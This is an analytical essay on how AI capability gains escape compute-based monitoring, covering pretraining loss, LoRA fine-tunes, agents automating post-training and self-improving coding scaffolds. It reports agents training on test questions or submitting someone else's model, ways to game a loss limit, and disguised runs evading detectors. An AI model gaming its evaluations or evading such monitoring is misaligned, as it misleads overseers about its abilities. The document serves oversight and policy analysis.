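OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or trained a smaller model for longer, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the training tasks and the compute for experiments. RL experiments are slower and more expensive with larger models. Competition also put OpenAI under pressure to release something soon.

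Total computing was a better indicator of OpenAI's progress than the size of its final training runs, which moved in the opposite direction. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Most of that growth could have gone into experiments, which leave detectable traces but are harder to recognize than the training of a flagship model.

Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. It cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and tripling post-training compute after that would double the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* similarly argued that if the boost from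 RL soon ended, it would have been a one-time gain of less than a year of progress. McCandlish's figures suggest that Anthropic has not returned to large runs as quickly, at least for released models.

### Equal runs with unequal results

Even when a monitor correctly identifies a pretraining run and measures its size, the quality of the resulting model also depends on the methods used. If two developers each train a model with 10^26 FLOP, but one has methods that need only a quarter of the compute to reach the same quality, that developer's model will be better.

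| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| H100s for 90 days | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Power | 45 MW | 45 MW |
| Efficiency of the methods | 1 | 4 |
| Compute run A's methods would need for the same result | 10^26 FLOP | 4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Power that would take | 45 MW | 180 MW |

Both runs draw the same power, but run B has a compute-equivalent gain of 4 over run A. Achieving that gain by using more compute would have required an extra 135 MW, which would have revealed it. Run B's developer could match run A's model with 8,000 chips and 11 MW.

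Some methods greatly improve efficiency only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its weights on each token. In his made-up figures, it improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A developer that discovered such a method in small experiments would gain little from it until it did a training run large enough to be visible. Davidson thinks this would only slightly slow a feedback loop in which AI keeps improving its own algorithms, because he guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months.

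The public also doesn't learn about a finished run quickly. Anthropic's December data include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. An observer could have seen a run end and waited months to learn how much better the model was.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss comes closer to measuring what a run has achieved. After pretraining, a developer gives the model text that it kept out of the training data and records the probability that the model assigns to each correct next token. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

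loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

The loss is also called log-perplexity (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*), and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 37% would have a loss of 0.99, and at 47% the loss would be 0.76.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of its internal code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, describes most AI methods as ways of harnessing intelligence that comes from learning to predict data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems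 once the loss reached about 0.76.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 of the models for METR. They fitted two straight lines to the losses and placed the break in February 2026:

- **Before the break:** loss fell by about 0.022 a year
- **After the break:** loss fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast

A fall of 0.12 takes nine months at the later rate and would have taken more than five years at the earlier one. The exact ratio is uncertain because few models came out after the break. Other ways of fitting the trend give speed-ups of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work.

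### Why the loss fell faster

One explanation is that research has sped up, perhaps because AI now does more of it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of discoveries about training algorithms as early as 2027. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently rather than using more of it. If so, much of the fall in loss came from changes like the one between run A and run B, which would not have shown up on a power meter.

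gw proposes a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its supply of chips and its stock of new ideas kept growing. Around March 2026, close to the break in METR's chart, it finished a model known as Spud. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The base model for GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later, by gw's reckoning, which leaves enough time for another large run. On this account, ordinary human research and unused chips produced a sudden catch-up. Some of the gain would then have come from bigger runs, which monitors could have seen.

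The flat stretch before 2026 supports gw. Mowshowitz notes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If the earlier rate was unusually low, comparing it with the later one exaggerates the acceleration. METR's two slopes together average only about 0.05 a year over the four years from late 2022.

Part of the curve's shape could also be an artefact of the measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out code is small. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that produces fewer, longer tokens makes each one harder to predict, so the average loss per token rises even if the model is equally good. Mowshowitz is unsure whether OpenAI corrected for this. An uncorrected change in 2024 could have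 hidden some of the earlier progress, but it could not by itself cause a break in 2026.

Anthropic's figures help separate these explanations. In an update described by Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss, measured on different data, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. A quirk of OpenAI's test would not affect Anthropic's results. But METR also notes that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat, as one would expect if OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up. A mixture of delayed scaling and faster research therefore fits better than either alone, though two companies' curves are weak evidence of how much each contributed.

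Knowing the compute used for each model would help more. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead of dates. If loss fell sharply while compute stayed level, better methods must have been responsible. Power records from OpenAI's sites could give rough estimates of this compute, so workload monitoring could help explain a gain even where it could not have measured it directly.

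### Capability gains that loss does not show

METR found no speedup in broader measures of capability to match the faster improvement in OpenAI's loss. It checked the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and its own METR Capability Index.

In a note of 5 December 2026, summarised by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest how OpenAI's models could have improved steadily while pretraining loss first stayed level and then dropped. A model's score depends on how well it predicts each token and on how effectively it uses many tokens to work through a problem. Reasoning models improved mainly in the second way, which pretraining loss does not measure. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from longer reasoning before 2026 and more from better pretraining afterwards. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its full reports.

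The timing of earlier gains fits the hypothesis. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and RL. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved in that period. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts to write working code and no external tools. This may be because recent RL training had not focused on work under such limits.

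Anthropic made a similar point with OpenAI's own models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and pointed out that loss does not depend on RL. He compared losses with scores on an Anthropic capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives these figures:

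| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The Rupture Brief reports equal losses for GPT-4o and o1 but a 15.5-point difference in capability. The equal losses are unsurprising, since two systems built on the same pretrained model would have the same loss by definition. The difference in capability is more informative because it arose after pretraining. GPT-4.5, which had a much larger pretraining run, scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also differ in capability at almost identical losses, with scores of 130, 133 and 140, according to oaoage.

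When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, post-training typically took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. If o1 was anywhere near typical, the larger gain came from post-training, which was far less conspicuous than pretraining. Reinforcement learning runs have grown since then, so a comparable gain today might require much more compute.

### Proposals to limit pretraining loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's record partly to support his proposal that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. One possible condition for crossing the first limit is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour. Pachocki expects further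 transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. If loss falls by 0.156 a year, it will go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

Such a limit would catch improvements that a limit on compute would miss. Runs A and B both use 10^26 FLOP, so a compute threshold treats them alike, but run B would produce a model with a lower loss. The limit would also apply in the same way whether people or AI systems had discovered the better methods.

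Comparing companies would take some care, because their tokenizers differ. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 90 for each. If one tokenizer divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the losses are:

- 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90
- 90 ÷ 130 ≈ 0.69

The second model would appear to be in Pachocki's window even though it predicts no better. Davidmanheim argues that Anthropic would be at this disadvantage, since its tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem, and OpenAI staff quickly replied that this would be easy. The companies would also need a shared test, because each now uses its own code.

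Beyond comparability, Kaplan objects that loss misses gains from RL and that a developer can shift the number through its choice of training set-up and test format. He warns that a limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into RL, and "that may be a more dangerous path". RL rewards a model for whatever scores well, which may include behaviour its developers did not intend. According to oaoage, he would track several measures together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

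If companies shifted towards RL, they would do less of the training that is easiest to recognise and more of the kind that consists largely of inference. A rule meant to slow AI development could therefore make the remaining development harder for anyone monitoring workloads to see.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports Pachocki's proposal but prefers other ways of slowing development. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that surpasses the best human researchers. That AI could probably then build more capable systems without breaching the limit. They also point out that a company could deliberately make a model score badly without making it less useful. For example, a model that never wrote the letter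 Z would have an infinite loss on any text containing one. Technical auditors would catch this trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from legitimate changes in training.

Their other main concern is that companies would keep discovering better methods that the limit prevented them from using. If a company later broke the limit, or the limit was relaxed, it could apply all of them at once. If those methods made training four times as efficient, a run no bigger than the company's last one would match a run four times the size. Rivals could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues still consider the proposal worthwhile, because it would gain time and companies could add further limits later. They would strengthen it by also restricting research into better pretraining algorithms.

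Someone has to check compliance with any limit. Outsiders can estimate the size of a run from its power use, but they cannot calculate loss without access to the pretrained model or the developer's records. Larsen and colleagues want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, and Kaplan's reply raises the possibility of evaluators working inside the companies. According to The Rupture Brief, the OpenAI essays provide for no outside checks. In one of them, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, say the company paused training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026. Workload monitoring could help test a claim like that, because stopping a large pretraining run leaves thousands of chips idle or frees them for visibly different work.

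## Small fine-tunes

A small fine-tune also changes a model's weights, but it can finish within an hour on a couple of servers.

### How a fine-tune works

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights the way pretraining does, but uses a small set of examples, usually questions with worked answers. The model learns to predict each answer from its question, and the run ends after a few passes through the set.

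This training takes little compute because there is so little text. *m1* (2025), which applied the *s1* recipe to medical questions, used the same five passes and 16 examples per update as *s1*. With 1,000 examples, that is about 310 updates. Even if every example were 10,000 tokens long, the run would cover only 50 million tokens, compared with 33 trillion for the 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example.

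Training the *s1* model on 1,000 carefully selected questions took 7 chip-hours and raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, from 8 of 30 problems to 15. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained it instead on all 59,000 questions they had collected, the training took 394 chip-hours and the score was 16. With 1,000 questions picked at random, the score was only 11. On a test this short, a difference of one or two problems could be luck, but the results suggest that careful selection can replace most of the computing.

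### What LoRA saves

If W is one of the model's original blocks of weights, which LoRA leaves fixed, and B and A are the two thin blocks it trains, the updated block is:

W′ = W + BA

Most versions also multiply BA by a constant. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, as in an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). B then has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The developer chooses r, called the rank, which determines how many weights LoRA trains:

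| Method | Trained weights in this block | Share of the block |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 2,097,152 | 12.5% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 131,072 | 0.8% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |

B starts out filled with zeros, so at first BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as before.

The biggest saving is in memory. Full fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up 1,120 gigabytes, which fills the memory of 14 H100s. LoRA freezes the original weights, which then need only 2 bytes each, or 140 gigabytes in total. If it adds 1% as many new weights, those need another 11 gigabytes. Two H100s could just hold both sets, and one or two more would leave room for intermediate results.

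LoRA saves less computing. For each block, training normally involves three calculations of equal size: running the text forward through the block, passing the error back through it, and working out how to change its weights. LoRA skips nearly all of the third because W stays fixed. That leaves slightly more than two-thirds of the operations, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines. The work still resembles training because the chips still pass errors backwards. However, a classifier caught disguised LoRA runs less than half the time when it had not been trained on that disguise.

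Thinking Machines compared LoRA, at ranks from 1 to 512, with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but on larger ones, low-rank versions fell behind once they ran out of capacity. But Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods change the structure of the weights in very different ways, so two models with equal scores on one test could still behave differently elsewhere.

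In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines had expected this because RL provides little information. If the model learns only whether each attempt was right, it gets about one bit per attempt. One of their experiments used 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which would provide about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA for the 8-billion-weight model trains about 3 million weights, far more than enough to store that information.

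Such runs can be very cheap. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes one that used LoRA and RL to substantially improve the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-weight model for about $9. That buys three or four H100-hours at $2.50 to $3 each. But LoRA doesn't reduce the number of attempts the model must generate, so an RL run that needs millions of long attempts still takes a lot of computing power.

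### Reinforcement learning on one example

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, with reinforcement learning on a single problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score.

Using one example does not make the run smaller. The model attempted the problem 1,024 times at each step, so the longest runs, of about 2,000 steps, involved about two million attempts. If each attempt took 1,000 tokens, such a run would take about 30 H100-hours at the speeds assumed earlier for RL. That is four times as many as the *s1* fine-tune took, for a model a twentieth of the size. Most of the gain came early, though. With one of the best examples, the average score over six maths tests rose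 by only 3.4 points between step 100 and step 1,540.

Wang and colleagues also ran versions of the experiment in which the model could not have learned any maths from the reward. In one, they rewarded it only for varied output, and it still reached 63.4%. In another, they replaced the correct answer with 929725, which the model never produced, and it reached 64.4%. With the correct answer and the same set-up, it reached 74.8%. About 70% of the gain therefore did not depend on rewarding correct answers. Much of it probably came from fixing the format. On one test problem, for example, the untrained model had repeated a stray word and never given a final answer.

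### What AI agents can do unaided

In these experiments, people chose the examples and set up the training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI agent can do that work alone. The agent gets a small pretrained model, a test on which to improve the model's score, internet access and one H100 for ten hours. It has to find or create the examples, write the training code and submit a trained model. It may not train on the test questions or submit somebody else's model.

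In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short programs. Claude began with 203,178 examples, but the training ran out of time after almost six hours. It then cut the set to 20,000, fixed a missing file and trained again with 30,000. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3%. The whole run took 9 hours and 20 minutes, and Claude's own inference cost $4.62.

Agents have improved quickly since Rank and colleagues published their first results in March 2026. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, give scores from a revised version of the benchmark as of 5 November:

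| | March 2026: seven tests, four small models | November 2026: six tests, Qwen3-4B only |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.5 | 15.5 |
| Best agent | 23.2 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 53.7 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Developer's own post-trained version | 51.1 | 61.2 |
| Share of the gap closed by the agent | 36% | 83% |

The two versions are not directly comparable, but the change of tests does not seem to explain the improvement. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that on the original seven tests, using Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5, compared with 4.5 for the untrained model and 44.8 for the developer's version. It closed 79% of the gap between them.

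Official post-training takes thousands of chip-hours, but it has to produce one model that is good at everything. The agents train a separate model for each test, which is much easier. Their results also vary by subject. Fable 5.1's models beat the official one at writing, health advice and programming, but scored 25% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 53% for the official model.

Agents can apply the same approach to behaviour. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to bypass safety training. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods and tested each one by training a model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip.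 They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general ability.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also worked on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults the researchers had addressed. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise about 150 methods while the researchers could not revise theirs. In week-long runs on models with 32 and 72 billion weights, teams of 12 agents reduced all ten faults together. The study was about making models safer rather than more capable, but the same cycle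 of proposing, training and scoring could improve anything that a test measures.

### Does fine-tuning add abilities?

A common objection to such results is that a small fine-tune mostly brings out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. Suppose a model solves a problem in only 2% of attempts. It will almost certainly fail if tested once, but it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98^100). If fine-tuning raises the success rate to 60%, the model appears to have learned something new, although it could already find the solution.

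Several of the results above support the objection. A model can't learn much maths from a reward for varied output. It also couldn't learn biology from a maths problem, yet *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that RL on one well-chosen maths problem improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes an even smaller relative of LoRA that can limit RL to training a single number. One number could strengthen a tendency the model already has, but could hardly store a new body of knowledge.

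The size of the gain also depends on the pretrained model. When Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one example raised its MATH500 score only from 40.8% to 45.8%. Thinking Machines note that Qwen's developers included data in pretraining that improves maths performance, so the Qwen models probably had more existing ability for fine-tuning to bring out. Muennighoff and colleagues similarly think that pretraining had already taught their model to reason and that the 1,000 examples activated this ability.

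There is also evidence that fine-tuning can add abilities, though most of it comes from larger sets of examples. Another model with 32 billion weights, trained by imitation on 800,000 examples instead of 1,000, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 50% for *s1*. Low-rank LoRA, which trains only a few weights, also falls behind on large sets. If fine-tuning only brought out existing abilities, those few weights should be enough however many examples there were. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) takes a position in between for RL, arguing that it contributes "a few decisions the base model would not make".

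Muennighoff and colleagues also gave the original model 64 attempts at each problem and took its most common answer, but it still did worse than the fine-tuned model. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a correct answer that appears in 2% of attempts would almost never win such a vote.

Small fine-tunes seem mainly to elicit abilities a model already has, and adding substantial new ones usually takes much more data and computing. This limits what a small fine-tune can do for a weak model, but it could produce a sudden gain in a model with large latent abilities. Users and regulators could miss those abilities beforehand because they see only what the model does in practice. The abilities would have come from a pretraining run months earlier. Monitors might have seen that run, but they could not have judged from its size how much ability remained unused.

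*No Second Run* (2026) suggests how much capability from pretraining a small fine-tune can bring out. Its model has 30 billion weights, with about 3 billion active on each token, and received only a light fine-tune on 6.33 billion tokens, without RL. It still had the highest average score on four tests of programming and computer security among a group of models that had mostly gone through full post-training. The fine-tune would take about 80 H100-hours at the speed assumed earlier. Differences in pretraining could explain part of the result, and the paper does not treat the comparison as like for like.

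Leading models have already had extensive post-training, so a small fine-tune may improve them less. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on one example raised the average score of a raw 1.5-billion-weight model by about 18 points, but raised the score of a similar model already trained to reason by only 6.9. PostTrainBench also starts from raw models, so its scores overstate how much ten chip-hours would improve a finished model.

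A finished model can still improve at work that its developer has not trained it for. Zheng and colleagues took a small step towards models that get better at improving models. They fine-tuned GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model, on 350 records of AI agents training other models, and its PostTrainBench score rose from 36.6 to 48.2. If each update used 32 segments of these records, as their settings suggest, the fine-tune took only about 24 updates. Some of the training data related to the benchmark's programming test, but that test accounts for just half a point of the gain. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes another such step, a similar project that generates practice tasks so that agents can learn from their own attempts.

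### Access and scoring

Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, or to someone who will change them on request. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it. For some closed models, customers can send examples to a provider, which trains the model and keeps the weights. *ALTO* (2026) lists Microsoft's Azure, Amazon and Google as selling LoRA fine-tuning this way. An AI agent that can only prompt a model cannot fine-tune it. None of the agents described above changed its own weights.

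The developer or agent also needs a reliable way to score the results. A model learns nothing from RL on a task if every attempt fails, because there is no success to reinforce. Fine-tuning by imitation avoids this problem, but someone has to supply good answers. *s1* got them from a stronger model, which the developer of the world's best model could not do.

A bad score can be worse than none, because training will exploit its weaknesses. When Chen and colleagues' agents optimised for only one test of a fault, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Rank and colleagues found agents training on the test questions and submitting a model that someone else had already trained. Small fine-tunes are therefore best suited to work that a program can check, such as maths and code. Much AI research is also code with measurable results, which makes rapid gains harder to slow.

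### When small runs add up

The table below compares the computing power used by these experiments with that used by two larger jobs. It excludes the agents' own inference and the work of preparing examples.

| Job | Chip-hours | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| *s1* fine-tune | 7 | 16 H100s for 26 minutes |
| One PostTrainBench run | 10 | One H100 for ten hours |
| RL on one example (estimate) | 30 | One H100 for 30 hours |
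| About 150 trials for one fault in the Anthropic study | 75 | Five H200s for 15 hours |
| 1,000 trials of the *s1* recipe on a model with 500 billion active weights (estimate) | 110,000 | 150 H100s for a month |
| 10^26 FLOP pretraining run | 70 million | 32,000 H100s for 90 days |

The estimate for 1,000 trials assumes that the computing needed grows in proportion to the number of active weights, which gives about 110 chip-hours per trial. With full fine-tuning, each trial would need at least 100 H100s to fit the model in memory and would take about an hour. Even 1,000 trials would draw only about 0.2 MW on average, a fiftieth of the power at which satellite searches have worked.

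Preparing examples can take more computing than training on them. If each of the 350 records used for GLM-5.3 came from a ten-hour run on one chip, producing them took 3,500 chip-hours, not counting the records that Zheng and colleagues rejected.

A developer would have to run about 10,000 single-chip experiments at once to fill a 10 MW site. The site would be visible from outside, but its power use would not rise and fall in the regular rhythm of one large run, because the experiments would be independent. In cloud records, 100,000 fine-tunes the size of *s1* would reach the limit of 10^24 operations that Seferis and Fist suggest. Because there would be little traffic between the jobs, the total would count only as potential training under their rule. An inspector who followed it up would have to distinguish one developer's search for a better model from the thousands of ordinary fine-tunes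 that cloud customers run.

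## Scaffolds, tools and prompts

An AI system can also improve without any training. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, with θ for the model and Σ for the scaffold, only Σ then changes from one version to the next:

(θ, Σ₀) → (θ, Σ₁) → (θ, Σ₂) → …

An inspector who compared the weights before and after such an improvement would find two identical copies.

Coding agents, which write and run software, are well suited to this route because a scaffold is software. An agent that gets better at programming may also get better at rewriting its own scaffold, so one improvement could make the next easier.

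### One cycle of a self-improving agent

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, started with an agent that could open and overwrite files, run commands and hand parts of a job to helper agents. It then went through 15 rounds of the following cycle:

1. The agent attempts a fixed set of programming problems, and a program scores the results.
2. The best version so far reads the records of earlier versions, including their failures, and chooses something to improve.
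3. It writes the change into a copy of its own code, which can take about an hour.
4. The new version attempts the same problems.
5. If the new version has the highest score yet, the next round builds on it. Otherwise, the next round returns to the earlier leader.

The score also rewards low cost and speed:

score = 0.5 × share solved + 0.25 × (1 − cost ÷ $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time ÷ 300 seconds)

A version that solves 50% of the problems at $2 and 120 seconds each scores 0.60, which is lower than the 0.625 for a version that solves only 40% but costs $1 and takes 60 seconds per problem. The choice of score therefore determines what kind of agent the process produces.

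The main test used 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agent, which ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17% of them at the start and 53% in its best round. Progress was uneven, and the agent solved 47% in round 9 but 27% in round 13. The whole run cost about $7,000.

Much of the gain came from tools that the agent built for itself. At first it could edit a file only by rewriting all of it, so it wrote tools that edit selected lines. In round 9 it added a tool that finds where a program defines a given name.

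A second experiment, on maths and science questions, brought little improvement. The agent passed many of these questions to o3-mini, a model that OpenAI had already trained to reason at length. On its own, o3-mini averaged 83% on the two tests, but the agent started at 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that extra instructions about how to reason interrupted the model's reasoning. Scaffolds seem to help more when a model has to find files and run programs than when it only has to reason.

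### Building on weaker versions

The Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to a real system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces these proofs with tests on programming problems. The system keeps every version that can still edit code and sometimes builds on a weak version in case that leads to a better one.

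The chance of building on a particular version is proportional to:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (a − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n)

Here a is the share of problems the version solves, and n is the number of working versions built directly on it. A version that solves 50% and has no successors has a weight of 0.5. With nine successors, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as a version that solves 20% and has no successors.

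After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The starting scaffold was deliberately basic, so the system had many known techniques to rediscover. OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, scored 51% on the same SWE-bench tasks with the same model, so in two weeks the system had roughly matched, but not surpassed, the best openly available human design.

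Zhang and colleagues also ran simpler versions of the system to find out which parts mattered:

| How the system chooses and makes changes | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% |
| Always builds on the best version | 39.7% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working version | 23.0% |

When the original agent made every change, the score still rose by 19 points, so most of the 30-point gain did not require the agent to become better at improving itself. The other 11 points are weak evidence that improvements can build on one another. The full system cost more than twice as much to run as the version in which the original agent made every change, and Zhang and colleagues repeated only the Polyglot experiment.

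The improved scaffold also worked with other models. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. With the original scaffold, this newer model had done no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a poor scaffold had hidden its advantage. Improvements do not always transfer this well. The scaffold from the Polyglot run, which had used o3-mini to solve the exercises, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Polyglot score by only 1.2 points.

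### Reducing the cost of testing

Most of the $22,000 went to testing. Testing a version on 60 problems cost about $350, and about 41 of the 80 new versions could edit code well enough to take this test. That comes to about $14,400, or 65% of the total, before counting short tests of the failed versions and longer tests of the best ones.

One way to save money is to learn more from each test. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mendel Gödel Machine*. In earlier systems, each change responded to a single failed attempt. Their system can also compare one version's attempts at two tasks, or two versions' attempts at the same task.

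Suppose a task depends on ten parts of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. If the task fails, any of the ten could be the cause. If a second task fails for the same reason but depends on only two of those parts, the cause is one of those two. The chance of guessing the faulty part rises from 10% to 50% without any additional testing.

Liu and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, and allowed 200 attempts at tasks and 24 changes to the scaffold. They compared their system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which favours versions whose successors do well, on the same budget:

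| Test (60 tasks each) | Start | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% | 40 hours |
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% | 96 hours |

The times are for the Mendel Gödel Machine, whose Polyglot score fell to 74.6% when the researchers removed comparisons between versions, and to 79.7% when they removed comparisons between tasks. They ran few repeats, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The improved Polyglot scaffold also raised the same model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, from 16.7% to 26.7%.

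Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, went further by not testing new versions on tasks during the search. Their system, ELITE, has the agent read its own code and propose seven improvements. It makes each change in a separate copy of the code, and automatic checks reject copies that do not run or break basic rules. The agent then compares the remaining changes and writes a new version that combines the compatible ones.

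In one round, for example, one copy reported whether a command had failed but stalled when the command produced a lot of text. Another handled long output but did not report failures. A version combining the two returned all 100,000 lines of a test output and the correct failure code.

The table compares ELITE with the two older systems. All three started from the same scaffold and used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scores are averages over three runs of each system. The number of changes is each system's reported rate multiplied by its running time.

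| | Start | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Attempts at tasks during the search | – | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Attempted changes to the scaffold | – | 25 | 59 | 80 |
| Tokens | – | 2.9 billion | 2.1 billion | 80 million |
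| Time | – | 43 hours | 16 hours | 5 hours |
| Cost | – | $45 | $30 | $8 |

ELITE used about a million tokens per attempted change, and the Darwin Gödel Machine used about 116 million. If making a change took about as many tokens in both systems, testing accounted for about 99% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's token use.

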